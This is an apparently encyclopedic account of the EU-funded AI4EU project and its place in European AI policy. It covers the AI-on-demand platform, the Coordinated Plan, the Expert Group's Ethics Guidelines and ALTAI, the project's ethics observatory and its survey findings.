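# AI4EU in European Union AI policy: the Coordinated Plan, the High-Level Expert Group and the White Paper

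## What AI4EU was and the policy setting it worked in

AI4EU was a European research and innovation project that ran from 1 January 2019 to 31 December 2021. Its partners built the first version of the European AI-on-demand platform, a shared online access point to AI tools, data, expertise and computing. The French defence and electronics company Thales led the project, and Horizon 2020, the European Union's research funding programme for 2014 to 2020, paid for it.

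AI4EU is one of the few Horizon 2020 projects with a place in the history of EU policy, because the European Commission, the EU's executive, promised an AI platform in its strategy of April 2018 and then paid the project to build it. AI4EU also ran during much of the work that led to the EU's AI Act. Its partners signed their grant agreement five days after the Commission published a joint AI plan with the member states, and they finished about eight months after the Commission proposed the Act. Two of their tasks, writing a research agenda for European AI and setting up an observatory on AI ethics, were closely related to policy. The project could have shaped policy or simply carried out what the Commission had already decided.

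### Partners and money

The Commission and the partners signed grant agreement 825619 on 12 December 2018. According to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a news notice published that day, the consortium had 79 partners in 21 countries and would receive €20 million over three years. The partners first met in Barcelona on 10 January 2019. In a Commission statement that day, also published as EU Reporter's *#ArtificialIntelligence* (2019), Commissioners Andrus Ansip and Mariya Gabriel said that AI4EU would help bring AI to "small businesses, non-tech companies and public administrations". The statement put the Commission's AI spending under Horizon 2020 at €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020, so AI4EU's grant was a little over one per cent of that.

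Later accounts, including Köhler and Friedmann's *The European AI-on-Demand Platform* (2021), give the number of partners as 80. Joachim Köhler, of the German research organisation Fraunhofer, was the project's technical coordinator. The paper describes nine work packages, which covered management, the platform's design, its content, the community around it, ethical and legal questions, pilot projects, research, help for small firms and the research agenda. AI4EU listed five themes for its research. Roughly, explainable AI is AI that people can understand, physical AI acts in the physical world, verifiable AI can be checked by engineers, collaborative AI works alongside people, and integrative AI combines several AI techniques.

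The partners set aside €3 million of the €20 million for companies outside the consortium. EU officials call this financial support to third parties, or cascade funding, in which the project holds its own competition and passes part of its grant on to the winners. In February 2021 AI4EU opened a call for 41 "solutions providers", each of which could receive up to €70,000 to develop and test a solution to a specific problem using AI resources from the platform (AI4EU, 2021). The maximum total was €2.87 million, so this call alone could have used nearly all of the €3 million.

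### What the partners had delivered by the end of 2021

The project's last periodic report to the Commission covers July 2020 to December 2021. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, its summary in the EU's research results database, CORDIS, describes two main pieces of software. One was a community website with news, events and a catalogue of 89 AI assets. The other, AI4EU Experiments, was a tool for assembling AI applications from ready-made parts. The partners built it on Acumos, an open-source framework from the Linux Foundation. They also added a search engine and a single login that used the Commission's account system.

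In AI4EU Experiments, a developer packaged a model as a container, a bundle of software that holds everything the model needs to run, and published it in an online marketplace. Another user could find it there, connect it to other components in a visual editor, and install the finished application on local machines or in the cloud. The visual editor was meant to let users build and test applications without programming.

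The partners also made the platform work with six others:

- OpenML, a repository of machine-learning datasets and experiments
- BEAT, which researchers use to evaluate machine-learning systems
- MUNDI and WEkEO, both of which give access to European satellite data
- IDSA, an association that develops standards for data sharing
- Hub'Eau, a French public service for data on water

Eight industrial pilots ran on the platform. They had three jobs: to tell the developers what industry needed, to try out features early, and to supply components for the catalogue (AI4EU, 2021). Four of the eight dealt with services for citizens, manufacturing, agriculture and the "internet of things" (networks of connected devices). The 41 solution providers also tested the platform, with mentoring from the partners. Their participation is limited evidence of demand, because they came through a programme that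 offered them money to use the platform.

Other figures from the same weeks do not match the 89 assets. In a news item on the last general assembly, dated 20 December 2021, AI4EU (2021) reported more than 128 AI assets, more than 250 models in the marketplace, and more than 400 registered and active users of AI4EU Experiments. The partners may have counted different things or counted on different days. The figure of 89 is safer for the catalogue because it comes from the formal report to the Commission. By any of these counts, the platform was a working product with few users, well short of the single access point for all users that the Commission had promised. These figures count what was on the platform or who had an account, so they do not show how many firms took up AI because of it.

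The project also had to submit many written reports to the Commission. CORDIS lists several versions of the research agenda, an evaluation of the pilots, a design method built around values, reports on the ethics observatory, and a report on setting up an AI4EU association. The title closest to policy is that of a report on the project's ethical, legal and socio-economic activities "in the EU working groups". It shows that the partners had to report on such activities, but it is not evidence that the working groups used anything from them.

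The Commission had expected an AI4EU Foundation to keep the platform running after the grant ended. *AI4EU*, a page by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, one of the partners, describes the foundation as already established. But the page follows the original project summary almost line by line, with the verbs changed to the past tense, so it is weak evidence that the foundation was set up. At the last general assembly, the partners heard that Fraunhofer would host the platform and that affiliated EU projects would sustain it. Two later projects, AI4Europe and DeployAI, were running it in 2025, according to the AI-on-Demand Platform (2025).

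### Digital Innovation Hubs

The Commission meant to reach small firms through Digital Innovation Hubs as well as a website. These regional centres help public bodies and companies, especially small ones, try out digital technology. A hub usually has a technical university or research organisation at its core. Its staff offer access to equipment and testing, advice on finance, market information and contacts.

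The European Commission's 2018 strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, gives the example of a small company that makes metal parts for the car industry and asks its regional hub how AI might improve its manufacturing. Experts from the hub visit the factory, study the production process, consult AI specialists elsewhere in the network, make a proposal and then carry it out, with the EU paying part of the cost. More than 400 hubs existed in 2018, and the Commission expected AI4EU to work closely with those that specialised in robotics. Firms do not have to use a hub, and hubs have no authority over the firms they advise.

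### What each policy instrument can oblige anyone to do

AI4EU worked among official documents that look alike but differ greatly in legal force. Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists the EU's legal acts. Regulations, directives and decisions bind those they address. Recommendations and opinions "have no binding force", according to the treaty text reprinted in Mannheim University Library's *Official EU Documents*. Most of the texts that matter here are not on the list. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal portal, classes them in *Atypical acts* as acts that have developed through practice and whose use is mostly political.

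A Communication, such as the 2018 AI strategy, is a paper in which the Commission sets out a new policy or programme. The Council's definition, recorded in the Irish terminology database Gaois, describes such papers as "having no legal significance". The Commission cannot use a Communication to make a government spend money or a company change its product, but it can commit itself politically, and governments and members of the European Parliament can later ask what became of the promise. A footnote to the strategy limited the Commission's commitment by making the planned actions subject to later revision of the Horizon 2020 work programme, a process in which committees of national officials take part.

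The Coordinated Plan of December 2018 was a Communication with a long annex. Agreement with the member states gave it more political weight than an ordinary Communication, but no more legal force. Officials from the member states, Norway and Switzerland had discussed its contents with the Commission between June and November. In the annex, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), member states "are encouraged" to have national AI strategies by mid-2019, and each decides the form, contents and governance of its own. Elsewhere the wording is firmer, and member states "will map" their AI research centres during 2019. But the means of enforcement were an annual review and a group of officials due to meet at least twice a year. The Commission's budget figures for 2020 onwards also depended on laws, work programmes and yearly budgets that did not yet exist.

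The European Commission's *Horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016) describes **expert groups** as "consultative bodies" that give the Commission advice and expertise, including when it prepares laws and policies. The Commission does not have to follow their advice. Members can be organisations, such as companies, universities and campaign groups, or individuals who sit in a personal capacity. Those individuals must act independently and declare any conflicts of interest, so a researcher who sits in a personal capacity does not represent the research projects they work on.

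In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 members from universities, business and civil society to the High-Level Expert Group on AI. At the same time it opened the European AI Alliance, a public forum for discussing AI policy (European Commission, *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance*, 2018). In its first year the group wrote its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI and 33 policy and investment recommendations, which the Commission lists as the group's two main results from that period. Neither text is binding unless a lawmaker, a funder or a company chooses to adopt it.

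**A white paper** contains proposals for EU action. According to EUR-Lex, its purpose is to start a debate that may lead to political agreement. Companies, associations and citizens can send in comments, and they have a reason to do so because white papers usually serve as the basis for one or more legislative proposals, according to EU Monitor's *White paper*. Legal duties follow only if the Commission proposes a law and the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, adopt it. The AI White Paper of February 2020 therefore imposed no obligations on developers, and neither did the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, until the legislators had passed it.

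AI4EU won its grant under ICT-26, a competitive funding call. Ideal-ist's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the call text, which required the winners to build a central point of access to AI knowledge, algorithms and tools, fill gaps in the technology, and write a research agenda that included ethical, legal and socio-economic aspects. The Commission suggested a grant of up to €20 million, with at most €3 million for third parties, and AI4EU matched both figures.

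Once the winners sign a grant agreement, they must do the work and report on it, and the Commission must pay their eligible costs. This is why the coordinators spent part of the last general assembly reminding partners of two reports due by the end of February 2022. The agreement binds only its signatories, and no one was obliged to follow the research agenda that AI4EU's partners were legally required to write.

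### Timeline, April 2018 to December 2021

The AI4EU consortium cannot have been the source of the Commission's promise to build an AI-on-demand platform, because the bidders wrote their proposals to a specification that the Commission had drawn up. The Commission opened the ICT-26 call on 31 October 2017 and closed it on 17 April 2018, eight days before it published the strategy that promised the platform. The Commission's Huet (2017), in *AI in Europe*, a set of slides about the call, had already put the platform's development under the heading "strategy". The dates do not rule out that some of the researchers who later joined AI4EU had pressed for such a call in 2017.

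| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 April 2018 | 24 member states and Norway sign a declaration of cooperation on AI |
| 17 April 2018 | The ICT-26 funding call closes |
| 25 April 2018 | The Commission publishes its AI strategy, COM(2018) 237 |
| 14 June 2018 | The Commission appoints the Expert Group and launches the European AI Alliance |
| 7 December 2018 | The Commission publishes the Coordinated Plan, COM(2018) 795 |
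| 12 December 2018 | The Commission and the partners sign the AI4EU grant agreement |
| 10 January 2019 | AI4EU holds its first meeting, in Barcelona |
| 8 April 2019 | The Expert Group publishes the Ethics Guidelines |
| June 2019 | The Expert Group publishes its policy and investment recommendations |
| 19 February 2020 | The Commission publishes the White Paper on AI, COM(2020) 65 |
| 17 June 2020 | ICT-49, a follow-up call for work on the platform, closes |
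| 25 February 2021 | AI4EU opens its call for 41 solution providers |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act and revises the Coordinated Plan |
| 31 December 2021 | AI4EU ends |

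## How the 2018 strategy and the Coordinated Plan used the platform

The Commission made an AI-on-demand platform part of its strategy on 25 April 2018, eight days after the bids to build one had come in. The platform had begun as a topic in a research programme and only later acquired a role in AI policy. In April it was one of the main ways the Commission proposed to reach small firms. The Coordinated Plan of December covered it in a few words of text and two footnotes.

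### A funding call that came before the strategy

Shared platforms and regional hubs were already part of the Commission's 2016 strategy for digitising European industry, before it had an AI policy. The European Commission's *Scoping Paper for Horizon 2020 work programme 2018-2020* (2017) was written to prepare the last Horizon 2020 work programme, the document that lists the topics on which researchers can bid. It listed AI among the new areas with high potential and proposed funding general AI technologies, along with AI research in fields such as robotics and big data, but it did not propose a platform.

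The European Commission's *Horizon 2020 Work Programme 2018-2020* (2017) is dated 27 October 2017, and bidding on its AI topic, ICT-26, opened four days later. That month the European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet, asked the Commission for a European approach to AI. The request almost certainly came too late to prompt the call.

The European Commission also planned a platform of this kind for interactive technologies such as virtual reality. In the topic just before ICT-26 in its revised *Horizon 2020 Work Programme 2018-2020* (2018), it asked for a platform that would gather knowledge, algorithms and tools and become a "unique access point" for companies. It suggested a grant of €3 million for that platform and up to €20 million for the AI one.

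The Commission wanted bids for ICT-26 to include, besides the platform itself, a business model, a study of what users needed, services to help people use the platform, and rules for governance, access and licensing. In late 2017 Huet, deputy head of the Commission's robotics and AI unit, told applicants that the Commission did not want small consortia, projects on a single application or a "simple repository" of software and data. It wanted Europe's major laboratories and industrial companies to take part, so the size of AI4EU's consortium, which had 79 partners, reflected the Commission's preference at least as much as the partners' own.

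For ICT-26, the Commission listed effects it hoped for, including "mobilising the entire European AI community", but it set no numerical target for the platform, such as a number of users, tools or firms. It did tell bidders for a nearby topic on the future of the internet to provide metrics for the impact they claimed.

### What the Commission promised in April 2018

The European Commission had three aims in its strategy, which it later called pillars:

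- to raise the EU's technological and industrial capacity and the uptake of AI
- to prepare for social and economic change
- to ensure an appropriate ethical and legal framework

The platform appears in the part of the 2018 strategy on capacity and uptake, but not in the parts on jobs and skills or on ethics and law.

In 2017 only 10% of small and medium-sized firms in the EU used big data analytics, compared with 25% of large ones. The Commission feared that without more investment Europe would end up using AI that others had developed. To help firms with little expertise, it proposed a "toolbox" made up of the platform, a network of hubs specialising in AI, and industrial data platforms with high-quality datasets.

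In the strategy, the Commission promised more than it had asked for in the call on which the researchers had just bid. It described a "single access point for all users" to AI resources, including computing power and data repositories. In the call, it had asked for a central point that would give access to knowledge, algorithms and tools, and would "facilitate the interaction" with existing data portals and computing services. A consortium could meet the call by linking to existing computing services, but a small firm that read the strategy might reasonably have expected the platform to provide computing power itself.

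That firm also would not have learned from the passage that bidding was over. The Commission wrote that it "will support the development" of a platform, as if the work lay ahead. It explained only in a footnote to the budget that the actions would come from the Horizon 2020 work programme.

The Commission turned to the European AI Alliance for the ethical side of its policy. It also called the Alliance a "multi-stakeholder platform", but meant a discussion forum unconnected to the AI-on-demand platform. AI4EU's work on ethics came from the call, not from any role the Commission gave the platform in the strategy.

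### Who would help the small firm

The strategy's example of a small maker of metal parts illustrates how the hubs and the platform were to divide the work, although the platform does not appear in it. The regional hub's experts must work with the firm on site, from the factory visit to the finished change.

If the experts propose a system to spot faulty parts in photographs, they need an algorithm that recognises images, data to train it on and computers to run the training. If each hub built up its own collection of these, more than 400 hubs would be doing the same work. With a shared platform, the experts could look there first, and the firm's owner might never see it.

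*Artificial Intelligence strategy for Europe* (Huet, 2018), a set of slides for a research conference in July 2018, described the platform and hubs together as a "distribution channel for AI" to local companies. In the 2018 strategy, the Commission similarly expected the hubs to be "instrumental" in giving firms access to the platform.

The platform's role overlapped with that of the hubs. The Commission also wanted the platform to analyse the business case for AI in each user's circumstances and to help users build AI into their products. A catalogue of software cannot do this work, which requires staff who know the firm, and in the example those staff work for the hub.

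The duty to cooperate also fell mostly on the platform's side. ICT-26 bidders had to plan how they would connect with the hubs, though only "as appropriate". The same work programme sets four general conditions for hub projects. One is to help build a network of hubs, but none is to connect with the AI platform. AI4EU's partners therefore couldn't use these conditions to object if a hub's staff looked for tools elsewhere.

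### The choice of AI4EU

The Commission budgeted €20 million for ICT-26 in 2018, enough for one full-size project. Under the call's rules, it had five months from the deadline to tell bidders the result and eight months to sign a grant agreement. It signed with AI4EU on 12 December 2018, five days before the eight months ran out.

Ideal-ist's *Artificial Intelligence in Horizon 2020 & Horizon Europe* (2018), the programme for a workshop on 4 December, is dated 20 November and already lists AI4EU as the project "to be supported" through ICT-26. The choice of AI4EU to build the platform was therefore public when the Commission published the Coordinated Plan on 7 December, although the Commission had not yet signed the grant.

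### The platform in the Coordinated Plan

The plan consists of a nine-page Communication and a 22-page annex. The platform appears in the Communication under the heading "Strengthening excellence in trustworthy AI technologies and broad diffusion". That section is about research centres, test sites and the uptake of AI, despite the word "trustworthy" in its heading.

After a sentence on funding Digital Innovation Hubs, the European Commission wrote that "the programme" would help AI spread in every EU country and "link to an AI on-demand-platform". Footnote 24, attached to those words, contains only AI4EU's web address.

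"The programme" here is Digital Europe, a funding programme that the Commission had proposed for 2021 to 2027, so the passage does not promise that the hubs would link to AI4EU. Digital Europe could start no earlier than the last year of AI4EU's grant. National governments' only task in this passage was to identify the AI hubs in their territory during 2019.

The Communication mentions the platform once more, in footnote 35, which accompanies a passage on common European data spaces. These spaces would bring together data from public bodies and companies. The footnote adds that links to data repositories would be available through the platform.

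The annex is the plan itself and contains the actions that the Commission and the member states had agreed. The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) mentions the platform in one sentence, about what hubs can do for small firms and public administrations. Hubs can help these organisations find datasets, develop algorithms and train AI, and can "link to computing facilities building on" the platform. The annex does not mention AI4EU by name.

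Neither text gives the platform a budget line, a target or a deadline, though other measures had them. The Commission wanted a first meeting of industry and research leaders in early 2019 and national AI strategies by mid-2019. It also set mid-2019 as the date for a support centre that would advise companies and public bodies on sharing data. In April 2018 it had said that this centre would be "closely linked" with the AI-on-demand platform, but the December annex does not mention the platform in its passage on the centre.

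AI4EU's call required it to write a European research agenda, and the European Commission wrote in *A partnership to develop an AI-on-demand platform for Europe*, a post about the chosen consortium, that the project's results would feed into a new agenda "for Europe". But the Coordinated Plan gave AI4EU no stated part in producing a common research and innovation agenda. The Commission planned to start with the companies and researchers in its existing partnerships on robotics and big data, and to have a group of chief executives and heads of research institutes develop the text. AI4EU's partners could still contribute, since many large organisations belonged to several of these networks, but the Commission did not make their agenda the basis for the common one.

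### How the money compares

AI4EU received about €20 million, or 1.3% of the €1.5 billion that the Commission planned to spend on AI under Horizon 2020 from 2018 to 2020. The University of Bologna, one of the partners, lists the exact grant as €19,999,997.38, just under the suggested maximum of €20 million. The Commission announced much larger sums for other measures in the plan's annex.

| Purpose | EU money | Period |
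|---|---|---|
| AI4EU | €20 million | 2019–2021 |
| Networks of AI research centres | €50 million | 2020 |
| Digital Innovation Hubs in areas relevant to AI | more than €100 million | 2019–2020 |
| Sector platforms and large-scale pilots, for example in energy and farming | about €390 million | 2019–2020 |

The hubs were to receive at least five times as much as AI4EU, over two years instead of three. The gap would widen after 2020, because the Commission proposed up to €900 million more for hubs and around €1.5 billion for test sites. However, these sums were for many projects, and AI4EU's grant was large for a single project. By comparison, the Commission suggested €7 million each for research projects on the future internet.

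Without the €3 million for outside companies, the consortium had €17 million for its 79 partners. That is an average of about €215,000 each, or €72,000 a year, which might pay for one researcher.

Few partners can have received close to the average. Tiedejatutkimus.fi's *A European AI On Demand Platform and Ecosystem*, a page in a Finnish research database, lists €4.86 million for the Thales company that coordinated the project, nearly a quarter of the grant. Orange, the French telecoms company, received about €272,000, the University of Siena about €78,000 and Unilever €5,456. A partner receiving as little as Unilever could attend some meetings and perhaps comment on a report, so the number of partners is a poor guide to how many organisations built the platform.

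### Flagship or existing project

AI4EU was arguably a flagship of the Coordinated Plan. It had a single large grant to build the access point that the Commission had promised in April. At the workshop three days before the plan came out, Ideal-ist gave AI4EU its own presentation, right after the Commission's. The Commission also cited the project's website before the grant agreement existed.

But most of this evidence concerns the April strategy or Horizon 2020. Commission officials seem to have treated the project and the plan separately. Huet's slides from early April 2019, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe & links to standardisation*, put the platform and AI4EU's address under the heading "Work Programme 2018-20". The slides on the Coordinated Plan come later in the presentation and mention neither.

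The missing budget line can be explained by the timing of AI4EU's grant. The annex mainly listed activities for 2019 and 2020, and the grant came from the 2018 budget, so the Commission had no new sum to announce. It is harder to explain why the annex didn't say what would follow the grant. Huet had told applicants as early as 2017 that support for the platform would continue in 2020, yet the Commission gave 2020 figures in the annex only for research centres and hubs, not for the platform.

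Further support came through another Horizon 2020 topic, ICT-49. According to the call text on CORDIS, *Artificial Intelligence on demand platform*, the topic "builds on" the platform from ICT-26 and is meant to bring in more users.

AI4EU is better read as an existing project that the Commission referred to in the plan. The plan gave the partners no money or tasks. If the Commission had left out footnote 24, the partners would still have signed the same grant agreement five days later and owed the Commission the same work.

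## AI4EU, the Ethics Guidelines and the European AI Alliance

AI4EU's clearest link to the Commission's work on AI ethics dates from autumn 2019, when its researchers interviewed organisations that were trying out the Expert Group's assessment list. The group had already finished the Ethics Guidelines.

### How the Expert Group wrote the Guidelines

The 52 experts published a first draft of the Ethics Guidelines on 18 December 2018, six days after the Commission and AI4EU's partners signed the grant agreement. For six weeks anyone, member or not, could comment through the European AI Alliance, the Commission's public forum, and more than 500 people and organisations did. Member state officials gave their views at a meeting on 22 January 2019, and the group published the final text on 8 April.

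Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group's work at the Commission, reports in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the comments often contradicted each other. Some readers found the draft too negative about AI, and others too optimistic. The sharpest disagreement was over whether to discuss machines that make moral decisions and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The experts also disagreed about this among themselves.

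In the final text, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. The experts started from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and "explicability", which roughly means that people can find out how a system works and why it produced a result. From these they derived seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety, including accuracy and resistance to attack
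- privacy and data governance
- transparency, which covers traceability, explanations and communication with users
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability, including audits and redress for people whom a system has harmed

The last chapter turns the requirements into an assessment list, a set of questions for organisations that develop or use AI.

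AI4EU cannot have shaped the first draft, because the project had not yet begun. Its partners first met midway through the consultation, so they could have submitted comments as a consortium, but no record of any has been found.

### AI4EU's part in the trial

The Commission tested the assessment list from June to December 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). They could answer an online survey, give an in-depth interview or send comments through the Alliance, according to the AI4EU platform's page *Ethic Assessment Tools*.

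AI4EU's ethics team ran the interviews, known as "deep dives". *Towards AI Governance* (Theodorou, 2020), a set of slides by one of the interviewers, describes how they worked. The team looked for up to 50 organisations among those that had registered their interest through the Alliance, and tried to cover different sectors, countries and types of organisation. It sent invitations in July and held the interviews between late September and early November. An average of 3.6 people from each organisation took part, including chief executives, data analysts and lawyers.

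Two of the 13 interviewers were Commission contractors. The others came from a consultancy, universities and research organisations, including the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, Fraunhofer and Umeå University in Sweden. Virginia Dignum of Umeå and Raja Chatila of Sorbonne University, both members of the Expert Group, coordinated the work, so it was not an outside evaluation of the list.

The organisations generally liked the list and found it useful for raising awareness, but they thought that 131 questions were too many and that much of the list was abstract or repetitive. It mixed questions about a whole company with questions about a single AI project. It also partly overlapped with data and privacy rules that banks and insurers already had. The organisations wanted definitions, worked examples and a layered or interactive format. They also suggested arranging the questions by risk and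 saying who in an organisation should answer each one.

On 17 July 2020 the Expert Group presented the revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). It is still a voluntary self-assessment built around the seven requirements. Its questions on accountability, for example, cover whether independent third parties can audit the system and whether people can seek redress if an application harms them, according to *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020), a post on the technology law blog Inside Global Tech.

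ALTAI has a glossary and an interactive web version, which match requests the organisations made in AI4EU's interviews. But people could have made the same requests in the survey or on the Alliance's forum, and AI4EU credits the revision to all three sources of feedback together. The experts kept the seven requirements as the structure instead of arranging the questions by risk. AI4EU therefore contributed to ALTAI, but nobody has shown which changes, if any, came from its interviews.

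### Other links, documented and presumed

| Possible link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| AI4EU collected feedback on the assessment list | Documented |
| That feedback changed particular parts of ALTAI | Presumed |
| Expert Group members worked on AI4EU | Documented for Dignum and Chatila |
| AI4EU influenced the Guidelines of April 2019 | Presumed, with no record found |
| AI4EU influenced the recommendations of June 2019 | Presumed, with no record found |
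| AI4EU hosted ALTAI | No record found; its platform linked to the tool |
| AI4EU was active in the Alliance | Documented only for recruiting organisations to interview |

At least five members of the Expert Group worked for organisations that took part in AI4EU. Besides Dignum and Chatila, they were Barry O'Sullivan (University College Cork), who was the group's vice-chair, Wilhelm Bauer (Fraunhofer) and Mari-Noëlle Jégo-Laveissière (Orange). Bauer's and Jégo-Laveissière's affiliations may mean very little, since Fraunhofer and Orange employ tens of thousands of people and an executive might not have followed this one research project. Three of the interviewers came from University College Cork, but that doesn't show that O'Sullivan worked on AI4EU.

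Dignum and Chatila are a stronger case because they worked for the project, but their influence on European AI ethics began before it. Both co-wrote a 2018 ethical framework for AI4People, a forum on AI's effects on society. AI4EU researchers wrote in 2021 that this framework had inspired the Guidelines. The two researchers' best-documented influence on the Guidelines therefore came from work they did before AI4EU.

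The Expert Group published its second report, the policy and investment recommendations, on 26 June 2019, when AI4EU was six months old. AI4EU's researchers summarised both of the group's reports in their own publications. Their summaries do not mention the project or the platform, but they list related ideas from the recommendations, such as shared testing facilities and trusted data spaces. Summaries can leave things out, so this is weak evidence that the reports themselves do not mention AI4EU. Even a mention would show only that the experts knew of the project.

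The Insight Centre, an Irish research centre for data analytics, hosts the web version of ALTAI on its site, where *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* introduces the tool. University College Cork, an AI4EU partner, is one of the universities behind the centre, but this connection does not make the tool an AI4EU product.

### Ethics by design and the Observatory

AI4EU's partners agreed their ethics tasks with the Commission four months before the final Guidelines came out. In the Coordinated Plan, the Commission promised to put "ethics by design" into its funding calls for AI. Under this principle, developers deal with ethical and legal questions from the start of a project. The promise came too late to affect AI4EU's call, which already covered ethical and legal questions.

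Two other EU-funded projects, SHERPA and SIENNA, set out to turn the principle into a full method. Brey and Dainow write in an article on ethics by design that this work began in 2019 with the Commission's approval. AI4EU worked on its own value-based design method, but this does not seem to have been the Commission's main source for ethics by design.

The project's other main ethics task was its Ethics Observatory, officially the Observatory on Society and Artificial Intelligence. Ca' Foscari University of Venice and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center set it up in 2019. *Ethical Observatory description of functions, oversight powers, specific agenda* (Scantamburlo, Steels and colleagues, 2019) set out the plan. Although the title mentions "oversight powers", the observatory's two main planned functions were to publish information and to build a community of experts and lay readers. The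 team did not want to compete with the Expert Group.

The team had hoped to publish something every week. By October 2021 it had put 119 items on the platform, but only 56 were articles. The rest were summaries of reports and entries for research centres and networks. In *Ethical Observatory Report*, the project's final account of this work, Cortés and Scantamburlo (2021) admit that the content fell short of what they had expected. Few people contributed without being asked, and moving to a new version of the platform interrupted publication for much of 2021. The team also invited seven companies to answer questions about responsible innovation, and three replied.

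The Observatory's working groups brought together eight people from AI4EU and 15 outside volunteers. One group applied ALTAI to a mortgage credit-scoring model at de Volksbank, a Dutch bank, and studied the ethics of a self-driving shuttle at the Politecnico di Milano. Another found about 100 university courses on AI ethics in 19 European countries. The report's list of outside activities includes seminars, conference talks and a radio discussion, but no contribution to the Alliance.

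### What transparency meant for a developer

The platform's ethics guide was a shortened version of ALTAI with 15 questions. Dignum, Nieves and colleagues wrote it mainly for developers who wanted to share applications through AI4EU's catalogue (*An Abbreviated Assessment List to Support the Responsible Development and Use*, 2021). A developer gives each answer two points if the application meets the criteria and evidence is available, one if it partly meets them, and none if it does not. Developers can also answer "not applicable".

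Four of the questions concern transparency. Suppose a developer wants to share a tool that assesses loan applications. To score two points on the first of these questions, the developer must give users five things:

- notice that the tool collects or processes their data
- information on which personal data it collects
- control over those data
- explanations of the tool's results
- information on who can audit the tool, when and how

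In practice the developer would have to write a notice, build a page where applicants can see and manage their data, add a function that explains each result, and publish the audit arrangements. A developer who did only some of this would score one point. The other three questions cover how open the data governance is, which laws and policies apply to the tool, and how much the developer has published about the design process.

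The guide's weakness is that developers assess their own work. Dignum and colleagues acknowledge that the score reflects an organisation's understanding and concern, not the quality of its system, and that it is not evidence of legal compliance. AI4EU used the guide to assess the 41 projects it had already selected in its open call, so no company could have lost its place because of a low score.

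The value-based design method was more ambitious. *Promoting European ethical, legal, cultural and socio-economic values for AI*, another page on the AI4EU platform, describes it as a precise method that industry can use. Researchers at Umeå published a detailed version of such an approach with AI4EU funding. Their paper, *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019), shows how to turn a value into rules that a computer can check. First, the developers interpret the value by agreeing on concrete norms and then on requirements for the system's inputs and outputs. Then they, or an auditor, observe whether the system keeps to those requirements.

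The paper's example is a system that decides on mortgages. To be fair to the customer, the bank might adopt the norm that it should grant a loan if monthly payments are below 30% of expected income. For fairness between customers, it might require the same decision for two people in the same five-year age band whose incomes differ by no more than $100 a month and whose loans differ by no more than $5,000. To protect privacy, it might use only information that customers already give to the tax agency. A monitoring program can then check applications and decisions against these norms without access to the model.

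This lets customers and regulators see the bank's definition of fairness and object to it, even if the model is too complex to explain. But a rejected applicant would learn only which norms the decision satisfied, not how the model had weighed the application. Good norms are also hard to write. One of the paper's examples caps the interest rate at 1.5 times the central bank's rate, so if the central bank's rate fell to zero, the bank could charge no interest. The method was still a sketch in 2019, and the researchers left its technical implementation to later work.

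The method and the Guidelines resemble each other partly because they share a source. AI4EU bases its method on work by the engineers' association IEEE and by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an older advisory body to the Commission. According to Smuha, a statement by that body was also the Expert Group's first theoretical input. The resemblance is therefore not evidence that either AI4EU or the Expert Group influenced the other.

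### What AI4EU found out about citizens, experts and governments

The Observatory's largest study surveyed 4,006 people in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Spain and Sweden. A market research company carried it out online in June 2021, with about 500 people in each country and quotas for age, gender and region. *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (Scantamburlo, Cortés and colleagues, 2023) gives the full results. The sample came from an online panel and was better educated than the population. About 31% of Europeans have any tertiary education, while 40% of the sample had a university degree.

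Around 60% of respondents approved of AI and 10% disapproved, although about half did not feel competent on the subject. Their approval depended on the use. In the preliminary results, 59% were comfortable with an AI system that managed their home's energy use, but only 45% with one that helped select job applicants. Of the seven requirements, they gave privacy the highest priority. They trusted universities and research centres most to make sure AI served the public. They trusted national governments and the EU no more than private technology companies, at about 54%.

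Only about 30% of respondents had heard of the Ethics Guidelines more than two years after the Expert Group published them, while 66% had heard of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The survey measured only whether people had heard of the Guidelines, so the share who knew their contents was probably smaller.

The Observatory also surveyed experts in computer science, law, philosophy and other fields. It put the questionnaire online in October 2021 and shared it through social media, AI4EU's community and other research networks. By the time of Cortés and Scantamburlo's report, 254 people had responded, but only half had finished the questionnaire. In the preliminary results, 56% said they were familiar with the Guidelines, and a fifth of those had used them. About 58% thought that non-binding principles and similar "soft law" would contribute little or nothing to trustworthy AI. The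 respondents chose to take part and many dropped out, so these percentages do not show what European experts believed overall.

For the third study, *Investing in AI for social good*, Foffano, Scantamburlo and Cortés (2022) read 15 national AI strategies and recorded what each government planned to fund. They found planned funding for socially useful purposes such as education, but thought that governments were neglecting other measures, including dialogue between the groups that AI affects and courses that combine technical and non-technical subjects. The study covers stated plans, not what governments went on to spend.

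These findings came too late to influence the Guidelines or the Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. They could have informed the later negotiations on the Act, but there is no record that legislators used them.

### Did voluntary ethics take the place of law?

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the Expert Group, helped to write the Guidelines and was one of their harshest critics. On the day they came out, he accused the EU of "ethics washing" in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He argued that industry had dominated the group and that "trustworthy AI" was a marketing story. The group had asked him to help draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons, but in the final text these became "critical concerns". He still thought the Guidelines were the best document of their kind in the world.

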